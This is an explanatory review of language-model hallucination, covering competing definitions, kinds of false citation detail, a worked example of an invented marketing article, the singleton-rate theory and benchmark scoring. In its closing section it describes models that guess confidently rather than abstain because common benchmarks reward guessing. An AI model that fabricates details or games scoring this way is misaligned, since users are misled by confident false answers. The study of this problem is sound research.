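# Where language models invent facts: citations, identifiers, dates, recent events and rarely covered topics

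## What counts as a hallucination, and the kinds researchers distinguish

A language model is a computer program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write their answers this way. Their text is nearly always fluent and much of it is true, but some of it is false and reads just like the rest, such as a wrong birthday, a court case that never happened or a scientific article that nobody wrote. Researchers call this *hallucination*, which in its broad sense covers any fluent model output that is false or that the material supplied to the model does not support.

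Models acquire most of their facts in *pretraining*. Developers collect a very large body of text, mostly web pages, books and papers, and adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until it predicts each next token in that text well. What the model retains about Thomas Edison or the Nile is stored in the same parameters as English grammar, not in a separate list, and neither pretraining nor later training gives it a way to look facts up. As Huang, Yu and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), pretraining produces a model that completes text, and developers then turn it into an assistant by *post-training*. They fine-tune it on pairs of instructions and good responses. They also collect people's rankings of alternative answers, fit a second model to those rankings, and adjust the language model toward answers that the second model scores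 highly.

A model's training data contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called the *knowledge cutoff*, which is June 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A product can work around this with a search tool, separate software that fetches web pages and adds their text to the model's input before it answers. Because the same model may answer from memory or from documents, researchers separate *closed-book tests*, where the model has only its parameters, from *search-enabled tests*, where it can also search the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that even systems with real search results invented 3–13% of the web addresses they gave.

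### Intrinsic and extrinsic

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it described the useful technique of filling in detail that a blurred image lacks. Researchers in translation and summarisation then used it for a fault. The definition the survey describes as standard is text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This definition requires a source, which was reasonable when nearly every task came with one.

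Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied the definition to summarisation in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Annotators read 500 BBC articles alongside one-sentence summaries and marked every span that the article did not support. They found such spans in more than 70% of the machine-written summaries. In the paper, a hallucination is *intrinsic* if it misuses information in the article and *extrinsic* if it adds information that is not there. The added information can be true, as when one system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 though the article never gave the year, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Those systems predate ChatGPT, so their error rates don't describe current models, but the two terms are still used.

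Ji and colleagues made the definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination stricter. A hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the source, as when an article says that American regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary gives the year as 2021. It is extrinsic if a reader cannot tell from the source whether it is false, as when the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention.

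When someone asks a chatbot a question without supplying an article, the answer has no source text to be faithful to. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from Meta, keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefines "extrinsic". Intrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the input. Extrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input can neither support nor refute. One example of the extrinsic kind is a model describing the book collection of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist.

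The redefinition is hard to apply to most commercial models because outsiders cannot read the training data to check directly whether a statement agrees with it. Bang and colleagues work around this by building questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and by asking about things that do not exist.

Other authors have used the pair in ways that do not match:

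| Source | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Misuses information in the source text | Adds information absent from the source text |
| Ji and colleagues | Contradicts the source text | The source text neither supports nor contradicts it |
| Bang and colleagues | Inconsistent with the input | Inconsistent with the training data |

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), a large audit of citations from ten models, swaps the *HalluLens* definitions by mistake. It says that *HalluLens* uses "intrinsic" for inconsistency with training data and "extrinsic" for departure from the input. The mistake does not affect its counts, and it still classifies invented citations as "extrinsic", as the actual *HalluLens* definition would. But its abstract also calls citation hallucination "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", which uses "intrinsic" in a third, unrelated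 sense to mean behaviour that would occur without anyone asking for citations.

*Text Generation* (2024), a literature review, confuses the categories as Naser does. It describes intrinsic hallucinations as unfaithful to "the training data or input text", two sources that *HalluLens* separates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the user's prompt, such as miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, and extrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict either the training data or external reality. Anyone comparing two reported rates of "extrinsic hallucination" first needs to check how each source defines the term.

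### Factuality and faithfulness

Huang and colleagues thought the older pair of categories was too narrow for chatbots, so they divided hallucinations into two different kinds. *Factuality* hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or can't be verified against them. *Faithfulness* hallucinations conflict with the user's instruction, the supplied text, or the rest of the answer. For example, a model might answer a question it was asked to translate, or derive 2x = 8 and then conclude that x = 3.

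Huang and colleagues divide factuality errors into two kinds. In a *factual contradiction*, the answer concerns real things but gets them wrong, for example by naming Edison as the inventor of the telephone. In a *factual fabrication*, the answer describes something of which there is no record, for example by blaming the building of the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger". They judge contradictions to be more frequent.

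Bang and colleagues object to the whole scheme because they consider factuality and hallucination separate problems. Suppose a model with a cutoff of September 2023 is asked, after the Paris Games of 2024, when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo, 2021. Bang and colleagues do not call this a hallucination, because the answer, though false, agrees with everything the model trained on. Huang and colleagues count it as a factual error like any other. A model tested on many questions about recent events will therefore have a high hallucination rate under Huang and colleagues' definition and possibly a low one under Bang and colleagues'. The neutral term is *stale answer*, meaning an answer that was true when the training data were written and no longer is.

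Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) state the disagreement exactly in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They ask evaluators to specify a reference world W, which fixes what counts as true, and a conflict policy P, which decides which source wins when two disagree. An answer contains a hallucination relative to W and P if at least one of its claims is false under them. A claim can also be "unknown", which does not automatically make it a hallucination. In their opening example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if W is the passage, but correct if W is the actual world. Similarly, the Tokyo answer is true in the world of the training data but false in today's world.

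This leaves open which W to choose. A reader deciding whether to trust a citation or a date would naturally choose the actual world at the time of asking. A stale answer then counts as a hallucination, though its cause and remedy differ from those of an invented bookstore.

### Ignorance, and error despite knowledge

Hallucinations can also be classified by whether the model lacked the fact or had it but failed to produce it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) call the first case HK− and the second HK+. They asked a model each trivia question six times. If the right answer never appeared, they recorded ignorance. If it appeared every time, they treated the fact as known and asked again under altered conditions, which ranged from an added instruction to be factual to a series of planted wrong answers.

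Three small open models then got between 4% and 24% of the known facts wrong. Even the mildest change, an instruction to be precise, could cause an error. After receiving it, one model that had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal switched to the Arctic fox. A further instruction to answer factually corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors made despite knowing the answer, depending on model and setting, but never more than about 3% of the errors from ignorance.

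Those models had seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than current systems, and the balance has since shifted. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could usually complete it when given the original passage leading up to it. They counted it as *known* only if the model could usually answer all four questions about it, two of which reversed the direction (for example, asking for the venue given the band instead of the band given the venue). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without intermediate reasoning, still failed to recall 25–33% of them.

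So missing knowledge explains little of the best models' error on these facts. But Wikipedia is about as favourable a source as one could pick, because developers are likely to prioritise it in training. The result does not show that the same models have encoded the page numbers of an obscure marketing article.

A third possibility is that the model learned something false. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) traced errors to public training corpora and sorted them into three types. In Type A, the correct fact was in the data. In Type B, the data contained a wrong fact, or a right one out of context. In Type C, neither was in the data and the model over-generalised. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was often in their training data (Type A). The names of nonexistent software packages, which look like pure invention, often appeared word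 for word in the training text (Type B), so the cause of an error can't be reliably inferred from its appearance.

The most recent classification comes from Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They test an error by rephrasing the question, varying the instructions and changing the sampling settings, without adding hints. If some version yields the right answer, the error is a *semantic illusion*. If no version does, and the model never expresses doubt, it is a *confabulation*. They don't count answers that express uncertainty as hallucinations, including *abstention*, where the model replies that it does not know. They admit that "confabulation" is a provisional label, because another rephrasing might still produce the right answer.

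"Confabulation" already had a nearly opposite technical meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Under Kim and colleagues' test, this error is a semantic illusion rather than a confabulation, because the right answer is recoverable.

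Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so.

### The word itself

Some researchers would drop the term "hallucination". In humans, it means perceiving something that isn't there, and language models don't perceive anything. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, want a more precise metaphor. The usual candidate is "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories produced without intent to deceive. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, object that "hallucination" stigmatises people who hallucinate, and prefer "AI misinformation".

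A more combative proposal is "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for its truth. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that "hallucination" wrongly suggests a system that normally tries to represent the world and occasionally fails. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, partly agrees. She argues that models can bullshit, in that they can answer factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that suitable guardrails can prevent this. The philosophical question is legitimate, but it has little bearing on which statements turn out false, and nearly all the evidence uses the word "hallucination".

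### Kinds of false detail

Finer categories are more useful for that evidence than any of the broad ones, because a wrong page number and a non-existent article require different checks.

| Kind | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The thing named does not exist | The Storyhouse bookstore |
| Blend | A fabrication assembled from parts of real items | One paper's authors under another paper's title |
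| Substitution | A real item stands in the wrong place | A valid identifier that belongs to a different paper |
| Corrupted field | The item exists, but a detail of it is wrong | A real article with invented co-authors |
| Omission | A needed detail is missing | An author list that stops too early |
| Stale answer | The answer was true at training time and no longer is | Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics |
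| Unsupported claim | The source exists but does not contain the finding | A real trial, cited for a result it did not report |

Most of these distinctions come from work on citations. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) ranks citation errors in three levels: works that do not exist, real works with some false details, and real works that are correctly described but do not support the claim. The third level is the hardest to catch because the reference itself passes every check. Ravichander and colleagues checked only whether a cited title existed and left false claims about real papers to future work.

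A substitution can pass a check that confirms only that the link works. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One had a valid preprint identifier that led to a real paper with a different title and different authors.

Omission is harder to classify. *HAD* (2025) counts leaving out key details as an error when it distorts the facts. But a model can also leave a blank as an honest way of abstaining, and some test designers tell it to leave a field empty when in doubt. Whether a blank counts against the model therefore depends on what the user asked for.

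Blends and corrupted fields are harder to separate than the table suggests. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) defines a "chimeric" reference as one whose elements are individually plausible, and partly drawn from real publications, but together describe nothing that exists. Yet two of the chimeras in its audit carried the correct identifier of the work they distorted, so they could also be called real references with badly corrupted fields. Ansari describes a similar case, in which the authors match a real 2020 paper but the title, publisher, volume, issue and pages are all wrong. Researchers who judge existence by title will count it as a fabrication, while those who start from the authors will count it as a corrupted record. Published rates of "fabricated citations" depend partly on this choice.

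### One invented article

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example that illustrates most of these distinctions. He asked GPT-4.1, with no search tool, for recent academic papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that scores customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. He specified that each entry should list the author, year, title, journal, volume, number and pages, in that order. The model returned an article titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" (CLV is customer lifetime value), which it attributed to Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, dated 2010, and said appeared in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, volume 12, number 1, pages 1 to 10.

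The citation is formatted correctly, but the article does not exist. Niimi traced the names Chitturi and Raghunathan to real research, the opening words "RFM and CLV" to the title of another real paper, and the journal name to a real journal. The rest of the title and the numerical details are made up.

The record as a whole is a fabrication, constructed as a blend. It is not a corrupted field, because it isn't a single real article with some details wrong. If the model had given the real "RFM and CLV" paper with another paper's page range, that would have been a substitution. The answer isn't stale either, since the article did not exist in 2010 or at any time after. Huang and colleagues would classify it as factual fabrication and could add a faithfulness error, because the user asked for recent work and got a reference dated fourteen years before the model's cutoff. It has no clear place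 under the older definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, because there is no source text to compare it with. Under *HalluLens* it is extrinsic, provided that no page in the training data listed the same false reference.

It is harder to tell whether the error came from a lack of knowledge. This article does not exist, so there were no facts about it for the model to learn. The model may well have learned correct details of real papers on RFM analysis, and a differently worded prompt might have led it to cite one, but we can't tell from a single response.

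The example also shows why partial checks mislead. Searches for the journal and for two of the authors succeed. Only a search for the full title, or a look at the journal's contents, shows that the paper doesn't exist. Accordingly, when Niimi scored 100 other citations, he judged whether each paper existed mainly by its title, then separated completely correct records from real papers with wrong details.

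### Where invention is said to concentrate

Researchers and users commonly name three areas where they think models invent the most facts. These are empirical claims, and any of them could be false, or true for a different reason than people assume.

One kind is a specific detail with a *learnable format*, a regular form that a model can reproduce without the correct content. Examples include volume and page numbers, case citations, package names and DOIs, the permanent codes that publishers assign to articles. Training data contains countless page ranges, but the pages of a given article appear perhaps once. Kalai and colleagues asked a large open model for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to give it only if it was known. Three attempts produced three different dates, all correctly formatted but wrong. A birthday is an *arbitrary fact*, one that no pattern predicts,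 and there is a statistical argument that models will get such facts wrong. If the format itself also contributes to invention, a model should invent an article's DOI more often than it misstates the article's subject.

Another is anything that happened after the knowledge cutoff. The model cannot have learned the answer, but instead of inventing one it might abstain or give an outdated answer, as in the Olympics case. A test can support the claim that fabrication rises only if it counts fabricated answers separately from abstentions and outdated answers.

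The last is the *long tail*, the many people, places and topics that each get little coverage. Bang and colleagues list such knowledge among the sources of hallucination, reasoning that the model fills gaps in what it learned. Calderon and colleagues, however, found that the best models had encoded popular and rare facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, while the difference in recall often exceeded 25 points. Rare topics may therefore produce more errors even when the model has encoded the facts.

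The three places also overlap. An article published in 2025 on a minor branch of marketing has a DOI, postdates GPT-4.1's cutoff and has few readers. If the model invents details about it, a researcher does not yet know which of those properties was responsible.

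## The statistical argument that facts without a pattern get invented

Two theory papers argue that a model trained only to predict text will get arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, wrong at a certain rate, even if every sentence in its training data is true. They propose estimating this rate by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, begin by distinguishing predicting text from writing it. Their example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", along with "salad", because people do write such sentences. But if the same program writes sentences by choosing among its own suggestions, nearly all the lunches it reports will be made up.

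### Counting the facts that are missing

A good predictor has to reserve some probability for facts absent from its training data. Kalai and Vempala estimate how much using the Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 beetles, and 120 of them are each the only one of their species in the catch. The method estimates a 12% chance (120 in 1,000) that the next beetle belongs to a species not yet caught.

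If you set aside one of the 1,000 beetles at random, the chance that its species doesn't occur among the other 999 is exactly 12%, because 12% of the beetles are the only one of their species in the sample. The next beetle you catch should belong to a new species about as often. This estimate is accurate for large samples. With 100 million observations, the bound used in the theory papers guarantees, with 99% probability, that it is within about 0.0006 of the true value.

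Kalai and Vempala apply a method for estimating unseen species to true statements. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next fact in natural text never appeared in the training data. They estimate it by the share of training facts that appear exactly once. They call these facts "monofacts", and later papers call them singletons.

The rest of the argument depends on *calibration*, which means that the probabilities a model gives to statements agree with how often those statements turn up in natural text. If 20% of lunch reports describe lunches that the training data never mentioned, a calibrated model also gives unseen lunch reports about 20% of its probability. It can't tell which of those lunches took place, and the lunches that didn't take place vastly outnumber those that did. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false reports. With 99% probability, in their simplest version:

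hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ possible false ones) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the last two terms are usually tiny. In general, the bound can't be much higher. Kalai and Vempala show this with a program that memorises every training fact and, at the Good–Turing rate, outputs a random unseen statement instead. The program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once.

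The argument uses a simple setting in which each document holds at most one fact, the model writes without a prompt, and "I don't know" is not a possible output.

### From writing to judging

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to cover prompts and abstention, using a different proof. They compared writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

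Take all plausible statements of some kind, such as sentences that give someone a birthday, and divide them into valid ones and errors. Now build a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier on this test. If there are E possible errors, count a statement as "judged valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as "judged an error" otherwise. For every model, the paper proves that

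error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ E) − δ

The factor of two comes from relating each kind of misjudgement to what the model writes. A false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but if the model accepts it, the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much.

Now suppose the model rejects true statements that account for 10% of natural text. They make up 5% of the test, because only half of the test is valid statements. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of its own output also consists of statements it rejects. It gives each of these statements so little probability that the few true ones can't account for much of that 10%. The rest is false, so a misjudgement rate of 5% again leads to an error rate of nearly 10%.

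The term δ measures miscalibration only at the threshold 1/E. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that gets a probability above 1/E from the model and the share of real text that does. Someone with access to the model's probabilities can estimate δ from a sample of each.

The link to judging also helps separate causes of error. Models rarely misspell words because bad spelling is easy to tell from good. Other errors occur because a model is too weak to capture a pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. To finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" using only the words "out of". It must therefore be wrong at least half the time across the two sentences. A model that uses more of the preceding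 text solves this problem. A better architecture doesn't help with arbitrary facts absent from the training data, because it has no information from which to learn them.

Both theory papers argue that writing one word at a time makes no statistical difference to hallucination, because any probability distribution over whole documents is equivalent to one over successive words. Some people blame word-by-word writing because a model can start a sentence that it has no true way of finishing. Both papers acknowledge that a particular architecture may add errors of its own.

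### The singleton-rate theorem

The theorem about single appearances assumes a world of arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, which nature picks at random from a set of equally likely candidates, independently of all other answers. The training data consist of N examples, each pairing a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". A question is a *singleton* if the data answer it exactly once, and the *singleton rate* is the number of singletons divided by N. With at least 99% probability, any training method produces a model with

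error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof's central step uses the fact that a model's parameters cannot depend on answers that were not in its training data. The unseen birthdays can therefore be treated as if they were chosen after training finished, so any judgement the model makes about them is right half the time on average. Doubling that misclassification rate, as in the general bound, gives the full missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

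The argument has since passed peer review. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents it in *Nature*, with a proof of the same formula in the supplementary information.

Here is the calculation for birthdays, with 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%:

| Term | What it stands for | Value |
|---|---|---|
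| Singleton rate | Birthdays stated exactly once, divided by all examples | 0.200 |
| 2/E | Allowance for two valid replies (the date and "I don't know") against 364 wrong dates | 0.0055 |
| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Allowance for chance in the sample: 145.5 ÷ 10,000 | 0.0146 |
| δ | Miscalibration of the trained model | Unknown |

The bound is 0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, or about 18% minus the miscalibration δ. If δ were 0.05, the model would have to be wrong at least 13% of the time. A companion result to the theorem shows that some perfectly calibrated method has an error rate of at most about 20.1% on these numbers. For large data sets, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

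The bound is weaker with fewer examples. With a million examples, the chance term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 8%. With 100,000, the bound drops below zero and is uninformative.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should err on at least 20% of birthday facts. This summary leaves out the correction terms and makes the 20% easy to misread, because the rate's denominator is training examples, including repeats, rather than people. If 20 million people have their birthday stated once and 10 million have it stated eight times each, there are 100 million examples and the singleton rate is 20%, even though two thirds of the people have their birthday stated only once.

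The error rate is weighted the same way, since the theorem assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often that person appears in the training data. Users who ask mostly about obscure people will see more errors than the bound suggests.

The formula uses the number of singletons because it indicates how many people's birthdays never appear in the training data. The theorem doesn't imply that a model gets the singletons themselves wrong. The program behind the companion result stores every birthday that appears even once, and errs only on people whose birthday never appears.

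### DOIs and case citations

Identifiers in citations are partly predictable. The DOI of the *Nature* article begins with 10.1038, the publisher's prefix, followed by s41586 for the journal, 026 for the year, and then the number 10549. A model that has read many of the journal's DOIs could produce everything before that number for any 2026 article, but it couldn't work out the number from the article's title or subject.

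American case citations are only partly predictable. In 347 U.S. 483, the citation for *Brown v. Board of Education*, "U.S." refers to the official reports of the Supreme Court, and the volume number, 347, follows roughly from the year. The page number, 483, depends on how much material comes before the case in that volume.

If those last digits count as an arbitrary fact, the arithmetic is much the same as for birthdays. There are 100,000 possible five-digit numbers, so the term 2/E falls to 0.00002. The term stays small even with a partial pattern. If a journal issued its numbers in order, so that the publication date narrowed the choice to 1,000 candidates, it would be 0.002. The theorem assumes that the answers are independent, which is not exactly true here because two articles never share a DOI, but the departure is minor.

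The singleton rate is a much bigger uncertainty. Kalai and Vempala, who originated the theory, doubt that it is high for references. Authors and institutions want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on a CV, on a university page and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles", except perhaps for very recent publications. In their view, the theory probably doesn't explain the invented references that made hallucination notorious, which may instead result from limited model capacity.

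However, their reasoning concerns titles and is weaker for identifiers. A reference list can name an article without its DOI, so a title may be common in the training data while its pairing with the DOI is rare. Thousands of documents repeat the citation of a landmark case, but perhaps only a few print the citation of a minor ruling. The theory papers do not count such pairings, and their examples of singleton rates are hypothetical.

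The singleton theorem may also not apply to an example in the 2025 paper, in which Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a wrong title and a wrong year. The real title, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (2001), probably appears on more than one web page. The chatbots may instead have failed to recall a title they had encoded. Calderon and colleagues found that the best models fail to recall many encoded facts, and the theorem does not cover such failures.

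The theorem covers base models answering questions whose answers are random and independent. Three claims extend it: that the last digits of an identifier behave like such answers, that many of these digits appear in the training data once or never, and that a finished chatbot retains the base model's tendencies. The theorem also doesn't predict what kind of error a model will make, because it counts a fabricated DOI and another paper's real DOI equally as wrong.

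### The premises

Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect base models to be calibrated. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. If δ, the measure of miscalibration, were not zero, one could lower the cross-entropy just by scaling the probabilities of all statements above the threshold up or down. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should learn to make it during training.

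There is less direct evidence. Both theory papers reprint a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, showing that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained model less so. GPT-4 is old, and answering multiple-choice questions is a different task from writing statements freely. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their kind of calibration may be intractable to measure for many models because any one fact can be phrased in so many ways.

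Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that bad calibration alone does not keep a model from hallucinating. They keep the setting in which Kalai and Vempala tied hallucination to calibration, but replace calibration with a simpler quantity, the *innovation rate*, the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Suppose false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one among those the model hasn't seen. Then, with 99% probability, hallucinations make up at least 99.99% of the model's innovation rate.

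Few of the possible statements missing from a model's training data are true, so a model that spreads its probability widely over them puts most of it on false ones. Concentrating the probability on a single unseen statement doesn't help, because the model has no basis for picking a true one and will almost certainly be wrong.

Das and Srivastava also show that adding training data does not help as long as the model still produces statements it has not seen. Kalai and Vempala had left open whether more data could remove hallucination altogether, because under their weaker assumptions their bound disappears as the training data grow.

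The argument depends largely on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If they are, and true statements are rare, then new statements will usually be false. The assumption is reasonable for facts like birthdays or what someone ate for lunch, but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can produce a true inequality that nobody ever wrote down. Kalai and Vempala exclude such "systematic" facts for that reason.

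The singleton theorem applies to questions with one correct answer, such as "What is this article's DOI?" It doesn't apply to "Give me recent papers on RFM analysis", the request that led GPT-4.1 to invent a marketing article, because that request has many correct answers and a model could give any real paper it can reproduce accurately. The general bound does apply, but it guarantees errors only to the extent that the model can't distinguish real papers from invented ones. A gap in the training data therefore explains a wrong identifier better than it explains an invented paper in reply to an open request.

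The argument assumes error-free training data. Real data contain mistakes, which models can repeat, as with the nonexistent package names that Ravichander and colleagues found word for word in training text. Kalai and colleagues expect such errors to raise hallucination rates above their bound. Kalai and Vempala note that real documents also contain many connected facts, and that this could conceivably make models hallucinate less than the theory requires.

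Adding many "I don't know" answers to the training data would not necessarily prevent invented facts, because the theorem already allows for any number of them. A calibrated base model abstains on a question as often as its training text does, and answers the rest of the time. But people who state an obscure person's birthday, in an obituary for instance, usually know it. The model learns to state a birthday as often as they do, even when it hasn't learned the date.

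### Experiments that vary how often facts appear

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how much repetition the training data contained. They began with bigram models, which predict each word or entry from the one before it. Each training statement was a film record giving an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. For each model, they drew 10,000 statements from distributions that ranged from heavy repetition to almost none, then had the model generate another 10,000 and checked those against the true records.

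The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that were singletons, from about 0% when none were to about 50% when all were. That is only half the singleton rate, which is consistent with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns chose not to fit a precise formula because the strength of each effect varied widely with the kind of model and the data.

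Next they fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, on invented biographies that each gave a person's name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. They fixed the sample size at 10,000 and varied the singleton rate from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on more repetitive data hallucinated less and learned faster. But with a fixed sample size, more repetition also means fewer different biographies to learn, so the experiment can't separate the effect of single appearances from that of having less to memorise.

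Miao and Kearns then held the singleton rate fixed and deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating a few training examples many times. In T5-Small, the smallest model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times each near the end of training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy stayed near its earlier level, which they describe as no loss, but it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

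The effect depended on the model's design. In two GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased hallucination, while repetition early in training reduced it by 8–10%. GPT-2 has the decoder-only design of most chatbots and T5 doesn't, so GPT-2's smaller figure is more relevant. All four models date from around 2019 and are tiny by present standards. The experiment supports the direction of the theory's prediction, but not any particular rate for a modern system. Kalai and Vempala were the paper's reviewers.

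Das and Srivastava later repeated the bigram type of experiment and found that innovation and hallucination rates matched exactly. They also trained models of this family on 2,350 customer reviews, varying how many preceding words each model used. Human and AI judges decided whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the share that were new. This test measures factual error less directly, since a text can fail by being gibberish. The experiment also did not vary how often each training example appeared.

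### Why hallucination is not inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that not all language models must hallucinate, although the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* may suggest that they must. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It could answer the questions it covers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and reply "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. Other researchers have argued on different grounds that all language models must hallucinate, including in the paper *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024).

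It would also be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, because people do not write "I don't know" nearly that often. In the birthday case, a model with no errors needs a δ of at least 0.18. Pretraining discourages so large a value, but post-training could still produce it. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. They do think accuracy will inevitably stay below 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

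A model that never invents a birthday will also decline some questions that a lucky guess would have answered correctly. In related work, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved that a program that sees only valid examples of an unknown language can eventually produce new strings that are all valid. But according to Kalai and colleagues' summary of this line of research, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or be unable to produce some valid output.

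### Scoring that rewards guessing

If post-training can teach a model to abstain, the theory of pretraining can't explain why finished chatbots still invent facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose and tune models by their scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions, and that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point, while "I don't know" scores zero. However unsure the model is, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

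On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. The company's newer GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, and 90% means a penalty of 9. (For 75% the 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* article.) Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams and in hallucination research. Kalai and colleagues add telling the model about the penalties and building them into the mainstream benchmarks,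 since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

Kalai and colleagues argue that search tools can supply missing facts but won't always stop a model from inventing them, because a search can fail, and under the usual scoring a model that has found nothing still gains by guessing.

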